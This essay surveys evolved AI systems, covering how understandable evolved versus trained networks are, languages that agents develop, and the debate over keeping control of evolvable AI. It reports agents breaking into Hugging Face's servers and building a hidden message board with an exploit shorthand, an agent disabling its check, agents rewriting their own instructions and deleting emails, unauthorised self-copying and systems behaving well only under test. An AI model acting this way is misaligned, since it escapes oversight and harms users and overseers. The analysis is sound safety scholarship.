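They could still determine whether the circuit would keep working, which matters most to an engineer. Every pulse returns the logic to the same resting state, so faults are unlikely to build up over time. People can therefore understand a system well enough to rely on it for one purpose without being able to explain the core of its mechanism.

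### Two networks that draw the same skull

To test whether evolution makes systems harder to understand than other methods do, researchers need pairs of systems that behave alike but have different origins. Kumar, Clune and colleagues created such pairs from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025).

A small neural network draws each Picbreeder image. The network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. The computer then mutated the parents' networks by changing the strengths of connections and sometimes adding neurons and connections.

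The team chose a network that draws a skull and rearranged its neurons into layers without changing what it calculated. They made a copy with the same layout but random connection strengths, and trained it with *gradient descent* to draw the same picture. This standard method for training neural networks repeatedly adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error. The copy learned to draw a skull that looks identical to the original.

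Each neuron in these networks also has a value for every position, so the team could draw its output as an image. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in early layers and persist, and separate neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The images from the trained network show an irregular patchwork of many more patterns, and their left and right sides do not match until the final layer.

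Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents a single idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in several disconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They say the evolved network has nearly the opposite, a *unified factored representation*.

Two hypothetical drawing programs show why a program's internal structure matters even when the pictures are the same. One program measures each point's distance from the vertical centre line, |x|, and draws an eye wherever |x| = 2. The other draws one eye at x = 2 and a second at x = −2. If someone changes the first 2 in each program to a 3, the first program moves both eyes outwards, while the second moves only one.

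The team made such changes to the real networks by varying one connection at a time. Varying a single connection in the evolved network could change the height of the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas varying any connection in the trained network only distorted the skull. The published examples show each network at its best, but the team also released the complete set.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the result in causal terms. Two networks can produce the same outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes inside them. So even a complete test of a system's behaviour, such as the one for sorting networks, does not show whether its insides are orderly.

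### Why the evolved networks are orderly

The comparison does not show that evolution in general builds orderly networks. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, instead of having people choose images. The networks that reproduced these images had significantly more neurons and connections than the original networks, which suggests they were also more tangled. The lack of a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

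The skull's ancestry suggests how this could work. Its ancestors became symmetrical long before they resembled a skull or even a face, and each later image inherited the symmetry. A search aimed directly at the skull does not need to find symmetry first and can learn each side separately. Fixing this later would require merging two procedures that already work.

However, Picbreeder is weak evidence about what evolution by survival alone would build. It had no target, but its visitors chose which images to breed. People tend to like symmetrical and regular images, so visitors probably chose networks with the same structure that the team later found. No one makes that choice in a world such as Tierra, where programs evolved tricks such as running each other's code.

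The trained network also had the unusually narrow task of learning a single picture, which a network can do by matching the pixels on each side without using the symmetry. If it had to draw billions of different skulls, it might do better to learn the symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen and leave the experiment to others. They doubt that it would solve the problem where data are scarce, as at the frontier of knowledge.

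The team did rule out some simpler explanations. They found the same contrast in two other images, in networks built from a more common type of neuron, and when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. An earlier study by Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Clune found that orderly networks were common in Picbreeder, including one type with separate controls for the size of an apple and the angle of its stem.

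The paper's evidence about language models is more mixed. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that it used different procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, but nobody can tell from its answers whether it had one procedure for adding or just more procedures that worked.

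Studies of networks' internals are more informative. Researchers found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Gradient descent produced this model, so evolution is not the only process that produces tangled solutions.

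### A cost on connections

Animal brains have specialised parts, although nobody selected animals for how neatly their brains are organised. In 2013, Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested whether selection pressure to limit connections could explain this. They evolved small networks to recognise patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels, with separate patterns on its left and right halves.

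When selection rewarded only performance, the networks tended to mix signals from the left and right halves. When it also favoured lower connection costs, evolution produced significantly more *modular* networks, whose neurons formed groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Some processed the two halves in separate modules. The modular networks also adapted more quickly to new tasks.

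A modular system is easier to explain because people can study one part at a time. In conventional circuit design, as Thompson describes it, engineers divide a system into parts that they can understand individually and limit how the parts interact. Nothing in the encoding Thompson used to evolve his circuit favoured modules, and he was not surprised that the circuit lacked them.

The 2013 result suggests that experimenters can make evolved systems easier to understand without designing the parts themselves. But the retina task divides naturally into two halves, and evolution may not find useful modules in a task that doesn't. Selecting for economy can also make systems harder to understand. Penalizing connections removes links between parts, but Hillis's search for the shortest program probably favored instructions that each did several jobs.

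### Source code and weights

Many newer evolutionary systems, such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, produce source code, which people can read. This allowed researchers to list what the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents had changed, and mathematicians to refine AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices. A large neural network, by contrast, has billions of unlabelled weights, and people cannot tell what a weight does just by reading its value.

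People can't always explain code that they can read. Hillis could read every instruction in his sorting programs. John Koza, who evolved formulas and programs in the same period, found that they were full of roundabout steps.

Longer programs are also harder to understand. Grabowski and colleagues could explain every part of a 16-instruction loop that counts steps, but few people could do the same for a program of 100,000 lines. A language model has learned to write the way people do, so its mutations should be easier to follow than random ones. But if selection rewards only the score, the code can still become harder to follow over many generations.

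People can read the code of agents that rewrite themselves, but not the weights of the language models those agents use. The code shows which tools an agent has and when it calls the model, but not why the model gives a particular answer, and much of the agent's behaviour depends on those answers.

The computer can keep every ancestor in digital evolution, which makes the results easier to explain. Pontes and colleagues used these records to trace learning in one Avida lineage to a single mutation. Thompson's circuit also made more sense once the researchers had found its ancestor. Such a history shows which change introduced an ability and what the organism could already do, even when the final version is too complicated to explain from its code alone. It is less useful when an ability depends on thousands of small changes.

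### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

People may be able to learn from a system even if they cannot explain all of it. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games to learn from. It trained by reinforcement learning, not evolution, but it raises the same question of whether people can understand a skill that no person taught.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters became better at solving such positions. The team concluded that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people do not yet have but could learn.

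This is good evidence that people can learn at least some ideas from a system that did not learn them from people, but it is less clear how far the result extends. The four players were among the best in the world, so others might have learned less. A player can also choose the right move without being able to state the concept. And the study tested only the concepts that the team had extracted and chosen to present, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people would be unable to learn.

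Chess is also a favourable case because its rules are familiar. The grandmasters already knew the pieces, the goal and thousands of standard positions. Hughes and colleagues similarly think people can learn from AlphaGo's strategies largely because people invented Go. Someone who wanted to learn from an organism in an unfamiliar artificial world would first have to work out what problems it was solving.

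### Languages that agents develop

When agents communicate in English, people can follow what they are doing by reading their messages. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes experiments on how agents move away from English. A team led by Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby built GlossoGen, a platform where language-model agents have to communicate to complete a task.

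One scenario involves a sick alien called a Veyru, a cube that emits sounds and colours. One agent is with the Veyru but knows nothing about its anatomy. The other, a doctor, has to rely on the first agent's description of the symptoms. The Veyru's condition gets worse the longer they take to communicate, so agents that repeat the task have a reason to find shorter ways of saying things. In another, a game called "Spot the Differences", agents under pressure developed a language of their own.

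The agents' language evolves here, while the weights of the language model can stay the same. Agents copy expressions from each other and change them, and they have a reason to keep the ones that save time. One of the team's questions is how new agents learn a language that earlier agents developed.

Languages that agents develop from a human language should be easier to decipher than ones that began from nothing. Suppose two agents shorten "the left side is flashing red" to "left red", and later to "LR". Someone with the full record can follow each step and check a guess against what the other agent did after reading the message, but "LR" would be hard to interpret without that record. So people can probably decipher many such languages with complete records and enough time, but this doesn't help someone who must decide immediately whether a message is harmless.

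Schmidt Sciences also cites a case from outside the laboratory's scenarios. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a team of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents created a hidden message board and developed a shorthand for sharing ways to exploit the system. The case is stronger evidence than a designed experiment because nobody had set out to study language, but it is only one incident.

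The team proposes a practical test of whether people understand such a system, which is whether a person can take over from one of the agents when necessary. They call this *interoperability*. The test is demanding because the person has to use the agents' language as well as recognise it. It is also more informative than asking observers whether they feel they understand.

### Does a system stop being open-ended when people lose track?

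Under the learnability condition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer remember enough of its past to make sense of what comes next. Hughes and colleagues add that a superhuman intelligence might have a much larger memory, and could still find a system open-ended after people can no longer follow it. They therefore want to give human observers priority when safety is at stake, and to guide open-ended systems towards knowledge that people can understand.

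It follows from the definition that a system people cannot follow is not open-ended for them, so no experiment could show this claim to be false. An evolving system could still produce more capable organisms after it had ceased to be open-ended for every human observer, just as a lecturer may carry on after a student can no longer follow the lecture.

Experiments are needed to find out whether people would lose track. The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that people can keep up in one domain, at least for a while. People can also pool their knowledge, write it down and find shorter ways to express it. Hughes and colleagues point out that human technology remains open-ended for people only because they can compress their knowledge enough to retain it collectively. No one knows whether this would be enough if a system invented new things much faster than people could study them.

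The learnability condition also measures whether an observer can predict what a system does, which doesn't require explaining it. An observer can predict every output of Hillis's sorting programs without knowing why they work, so a system can meet the condition while its inner workings remain obscure. Researchers would need a different test of understanding, such as whether people can predict the effect of changing one part, as Kumar and colleagues' comparison of single connections suggests.

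### The state of interpretability in late 2026

Most research on explaining neural networks concerns language models trained by gradient descent. For years, the most ambitious programme was to break a network into understandable components and describe how they work together, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had moved away from this programme. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

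Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring progress on them. Two leading teams with complete access to their companies' models therefore decided that their time was better spent on narrower questions, though neither change shows that full explanation is impossible.

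Researchers have made more progress on partial explanation. They have tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic uses such tools to help monitor its models in use, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. One of them, the *Jacobian lens*, identifies the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many such tables to estimate which words a pattern of internal activity makes more likely.

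For example, a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has might represent "spider" before it answers "eight". A good lens would reveal "spider" even if the model never wrote it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that sorts patterns of activity into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary results, it found such intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

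These tools are increasingly needed because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These methods would not transfer easily to a mind that evolved from nothing. The lens connects internal activity to words that the model can produce, and a language model has learned those words from people. An organism from a world without human language would have no such vocabulary. Researchers could still disable its parts, alter its connections and examine its ancestors, as Thompson did with the circuit, but they would have to supply the words for whatever they found. Even a language model could develop a concept that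 has no human word, and the lens might then show only the nearest words.

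## Whether people can keep control of an evolving system

People can control some things they do not understand. Farmers bred dogs and crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, because they could see which offspring they wanted and decide which ones reproduced. Researchers disagree about whether selective breeding would also control evolving AI, which can change much faster than a crop and is bred for intelligence.

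### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe a tension between creativity and control. The more freely a search explores, the less its designer can determine what it finds. They distinguish three levels at which the results can depart from the designer's wishes:

- The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes to get, which normally includes not harming anyone.
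- The *explicit incentives* are what the search actually rewards.
- The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are able to learn.

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually close to the result the designer wants. Someone who wants a program to recognise faces rewards it for recognising faces, although even such direct scores can mislead. In open-ended search, the incentive is only a guess about which conditions will eventually produce the desired result. A designer who hopes for intelligence may reward survival or novelty instead. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

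Their example is human evolution, treated as if someone had started it to create beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans evolved desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that served this incentive in their ancestors' surroundings, but acting on those desires no longer always serves it. People use birth control, and in rich countries obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

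Agents may pursue aims that made sense in the world where they evolved but do damage in another, and a designer cannot infer those aims from the reward. But Ecoffet and colleagues also think that nearly everything of moral worth in human life came from humans likewise pursuing aims other than reproduction. A society that cared only about reproduction would have dropped art, justice and most friendship as inefficient.

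Keeping agents strictly to their incentives also carries a risk. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, an agent's capability and its goals are independent, so an extremely capable agent could devote itself to making paper clips. An agent able to question its goals might abandon this one as pointless.

The human example may make departing from evolution's incentives look better than it is, because people judge the departure by values it produced. Someone who had started evolution to get as many descendants as possible would regard birth control as a failure. Agents that depart from their incentives help people only if their new aims suit people. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that this would be more likely if there are objective moral truths that any rational agent can discover. Philosophers dispute whether there are.

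People have had mixed success in controlling evolving organisms. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to breed bees that made more honey led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. The fox breeders chose the parents of every generation, whereas nobody controlled the reproduction of the bees and toads once they were loose.

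Ecoffet and colleagues also ask whether a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. An algorithm usually learns that a candidate is harmful by running it, which is acceptable in a simulated maze but not with a real robot or a program with internet access. They propose practising on harmless versions of the problem, such as a novelty search that tries to find as many behaviours as possible without once evaluating a robot that hits a wall. They offer few confident recommendations because little research existed on the subject.

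### Safety checks that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a safety check on an open-ended system need not hold for what the system produces later. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, in which an observer learns from past artifacts and predicts later ones. Let Mₜ be the observer's model after *t* artifacts, and let h(A) be the harm that artifact A causes, which is zero or more. The estimated risk of a future artifact is the harm that the observer expects on average:

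Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ].

An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a chosen limit ε. The check fails if there are two later artifacts, number t′ and then number t\*, for which

Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t\*) > ε.

Suppose a system keeps producing new programs to tidy up a company's files. Deleting important files counts as a harm of 100, and the limit is 1. After studying the first ten programs, an inspector makes the estimates below. The last column assumes the programs work only on copies of the files, which reduces the harm of a deletion to 10.

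| Program | Estimated chance of deleting important files | Risk with the original files | Risk with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 40th | 3% | 3 | 0.3 |

With the original files, the 12th program passes but the 40th fails, so the company should not treat approval of the 12th as approval of every later program.

The inequality defines what it means for a check to fail, but does not prove that checks on every open-ended system must fail. Novelty means only that some later artifacts are harder to predict, and an unpredictable artifact can be harmless, like a strange new chess opening. The argument must also assume that some unfamiliar artifacts are dangerous and have the opportunity to do damage. Sheth and colleagues give a second inequality of the same form for how well artifacts fit human values, and acknowledge that it does not follow from novelty and learnability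 alone.

The definition also leaves out the worst case, a danger that the observer does not suspect. Both risks are the observer's estimates at time *t*, so the inspector in the example already suspects that the 40th program may be dangerous. If the inspector put its chance of deleting files at 0.5 per cent when the true chance was 30 per cent, the check would appear to hold. An estimate cannot include a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, so inspectors would have to keep examining new artifacts as they appear.

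Sheth and colleagues cite incidents with OpenClaw agents, which are not fully open-ended but can act for long periods and change their own instructions. One agent lost an instruction to ask for confirmation when its working memory filled up, and began deleting its user's emails. This was more a memory failure than an example of novel behaviour. In a more relevant case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour. Nobody noticed for two weeks, by which time any check made before the job began would have applied to an agent with different instructions.

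They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They do not derive this claim, and it seems too strong. In the example, working on copies reduces the risk without making the programs less novel or slower to appear, though it may make them less useful.

### Competition and selfishness

Sheth and colleagues consider a single system that keeps changing. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) considers the whole population of AI systems that companies and armies build, copy and discard. Hendrycks argues that this population already meets the conditions for evolution, because AI systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. The systems do not have to reproduce biologically, since it is enough for developers to imitate a successful design.

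Hendrycks expects the result to be *selfish* AI, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and competitors will copy them. Even if some developers build considerate agents, less considerate ones may displace them.

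He also argues that testing cannot remove all deception. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during American government tests. If people shut down AI systems that behave badly in tests, the survivors will include systems that behave badly only outside tests, and these may become more common over time.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks draws extreme conclusions from a verbal argument, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models he could have used. Even a simple model helps show what his conclusion depends on. Suppose 1 per cent of agents evade rules, and companies copy them 5 per cent more often than the others in each generation. The rule-evading agents will make up half of the population after about 94 generations.

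If inspectors find and remove 10 per cent of the evasive agents in each generation, every 100 evasive agents will become 100 × 1.05 × 0.9 = 94.5 in the next generation, relative to the others, so they gradually disappear. In this model, inspectors need to catch just under 5 per cent per generation to stop the spread. But if a variant arises and they catch only 2 per cent of it per generation, it will grow by about 3 per cent per generation. Selection can therefore favour either honest or evasive agents, depending on how much reproductive advantage evasion gives and how often people detect it.

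### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for evolution, but point out that dog breeding does too. In their view, Hendrycks uses this broad definition to establish that AI evolves, then draws conclusions that hold only for *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. They consider the difference between blind selection and breeding crucial for predicting whether the offspring will be selfish.

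Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction and *feral* if it has escaped that control. Breeders of many kinds of dog selected against selfishness by removing aggressive animals and keeping obedient ones. AI companies similarly decide which models to develop and release, and try to weed out those that deceive or disobey.

Competition between companies does not necessarily undo this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer because passengers wanted safety and governments regulated the industry. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulating AI may be harder, since it has many more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand it less well.

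In their terminology, a "domesticated" AI can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill while controlling every step of its reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks that advanced AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger.

They consider the objection that an intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. This is a fair answer to the worry about deliberate deception, but selection can favour concealment without any motive. The agent that earned a perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine by disabling a check needed no motive, and neither did the organisms in Ofria's Avida experiment that stopped reproducing when they received the inputs used in his test.

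Floreano's robots also cast doubt on the view that controlling reproduction prevents deception. The researchers bred the robots, choosing every parent and writing the scoring rule, yet misleading signals still evolved within 500 generations. The robots misled each other rather than the researchers, who could see what was happening. Controlling reproduction is evidently not enough if the breeder's score rewards the wrong behaviour.

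### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* defines the term as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve.

The paper distinguishes two scenarios. In the *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as with AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment, as in Tierra, and human control weakens. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI, and both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario is the dangerous one. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a commentary on the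 paper, notes that the paper considers catastrophe less likely while people keep breeder-like control.

They expect that control to be difficult to keep. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, sets out several of their reasons:

- Farmers selected animals for traits that did not help them escape, such as giving more milk. Developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it to deceive them.
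- Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.
- AI can evolve faster than living things, because it can pass on what it has learned and design its own improvements instead of waiting for useful mutations.

None of this requires human-level intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals although it has no brain. *Robot Evolution* similarly argued in 2021 that evolving physical robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm through their strength or by cooperating in large numbers, as ants and wasps do.

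### Selection for intelligence and the number of breeders

Boudry replied in a letter to the same journal and at greater length elsewhere. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that AI is close to it. The paper's most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, and he points out that people chose the programming tests that determine which of its agents have offspring.

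He also denies that intelligence makes AI harder to control. For decades, developers have selected chess programs for strength, and programs that easily beat grandmasters are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for dominance would have to be programmed in or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while more general agents can also use their abilities to get around restrictions. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents that had not evolved a drive for dominance were capable enough to break into Hugging Face's servers, which were outside the test. This supports the claim that greater ability can weaken control, though it does not show that evolution was responsible.

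The two sides also disagree about AI models whose weights anyone can download. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when thousands of companies, hobbyists and criminals copy and modify such models, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. A company may select for obedience, but later users can select for the ability to hold people's attention or get past filters.

Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. No central authority planned the dog breeds either, and people who wanted different things from dogs bred very different animals. Harm that results from a criminal's choices comes from human intentions, not blind evolution.

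This seems right about where the selection comes from, but it is less reassuring about control. The population's safety depends on the breeder's judgment, and with thousands of breeders, a single careless or malicious one can release something that reproduces without supervision. Boudry himself thinks such a release is plausible at some point, by accident or on purpose.

### Judging from outward behaviour

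In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to evaluate them by how they behave (their phenotype), which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to detect. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A thousand tests would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but a million copies each doing ten tasks a day would cause about ten disasters a day.

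In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that people will probably evaluate AI systems by their behaviour without understanding their inner workings, and that this carries some risk. But he notes that breeders always worked this way, selecting dogs for their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. In an earlier paper, he and Friederich describe how such breeding can fail, giving the example of potato plants that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

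The history of breeding shows that people can reliably change common, visible traits in this way, but it is less reassuring about rare faults, which are the subject of the reply. People can stop planting a potato once they discover it is poisonous, but a program may have spread to a million computers before its fault appears. However, besides watching an AI agent's behaviour, inspectors can read its code and use interpretability tools, though both of these methods have limits.

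Boudry also rejects the claim that current language models deceive people for their own benefit. A moth whose wings mimic something else has no intentions, but its genes spread if the mimicry works. He argues that nothing similar happens to a language model in use, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fooled anyone. Whether deception helps a system reproduce is a useful test, and some evolutionary systems meet it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that fools the check scores higher and so is more likely to produce offspring.

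### What would happen after an escape

Boudry accepts that imperfect attempts to destroy feral AI would favour the variants that are hardest to destroy. He notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But he expects an endless contest rather than a catastrophe. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and decades of computer viruses have not brought down the world's computers, because defenders keep adapting. Obedient AI could also help hunt down feral AI.

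The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most viruses as a marginal case of evolution, because these programs copy themselves without mutating. Defenders have therefore mostly faced programs that change only when a person rewrites them. A feral AI that improved its own code could change much faster.

Biology also has less reassuring examples. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use cyanobacteria as one, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. When cyanobacteria evolved photosynthesis, they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. Unlike parasites, they did not need a living host, so their success did not depend on sparing other organisms. Whether feral AI would resemble a parasite or cyanobacteria depends on how much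 it would need people, for example to run power stations and repair computers.

Müller and colleagues conclude that governments should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They add that current models have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments, and that this copying, though not itself evolution, could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits people lose when they give up a technology. For example, several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

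Boudry and the three disagree less in practice than this exchange suggests, because he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), another version of his argument, also agrees with them that the AI debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence and too little on evolution. They mainly disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

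### Deciding when a system can evolve

A ban or a licence needs a test for which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a third letter in the exchange, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is too vague for regulators. They want an assessment to ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" It would look for five properties:

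- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its changes persist and pass to later versions, for example in its memory, tools or code.
- Something produces variation, such as self-modification or combining models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a test score, profit or the ability to avoid detection.
- It has access to the outside world, through a browser or rented computers, for example.

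Regulators could not judge how dangerous a system is simply by counting these properties. Tierra's programs have the first four, but they cannot leave their virtual computer. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has inheritance, variation and selection, but a fixed program runs the cycle and people choose the tests. An agent with internet access that rewrites its own instructions might have fewer of the properties and still be more dangerous.

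Rana and Singh call for thresholds but give no numerical ones. Most of their proposals are rules, such as bans on unsupervised deployment and on renting computers without human approval, and a requirement to test shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. These rules would be easier to enforce than a threshold for "evolvability", though someone would still have to decide which systems they apply to.

### Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

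Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose intervening at each point that evolution depends on. People would have to approve any copying or deployment. Developers would treat model variants as genetic material and track where they came from. Regular testing would penalize deception, so that selection worked against it. These proposals, like those of Rana and Singh, rest mainly on reasoning from biology and earlier digital evolution. Experiments described earlier give some indirect evidence about each proposal.

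**Limits on replication.** Evolution requires reproduction, so limits would work if people could enforce them. Tierra's virtual computer is an encouraging precedent, but useful agents need access to real computers, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows that an evaluation may not contain them. Szathmáry's institute says that human control over reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". Such control is hard to reconcile with models that anyone can download and copy.

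**Tracking lineages.** Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of changes to prompts, memories, tools and *adapters* (small sets of extra weights that modify a model). They also want agents to carry digital signatures that developers can revoke. As in Avida, such records can help people explain a change afterwards. They do less to prevent one, because the decisive steps that Ferguson and Ofria found had no common warning sign. A criminal who modifies a downloaded model would not keep such records.

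Of the ways to keep control, changing the selection pressures has the strongest evidence. Selection can quickly produce docile animals, as it did with foxes. Floreano's team evolved robots that sent useful signals instead of misleading ones by changing how they grouped the robots and chose the parents. The team did not have to detect or punish false signals, because a robot could no longer benefit by misleading its colony. But the robots were very simple and had no way to influence the researchers' choice of parents.

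Testing for deception is a less reliable way to change selection, since it rewards any agent that passes, deceptive or not. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve along with the system, so that agents cannot adapt to a fixed test. Hillis's sorting programs improved when the tests evolved against them, which supports the idea for faults that a test can recognise. Hillis could easily check whether a list was in order, but an overseer would often have no sure way to tell whether an agent was being deceptive.

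Sheth and colleagues also propose limiting how far each new artifact may differ from those that people have already judged safe. This would give inspectors time to keep up. But many small steps can add up to a large change, and a single mutation can produce a new ability, as happened in Avida. They describe their proposals as directions for research, not complete solutions.
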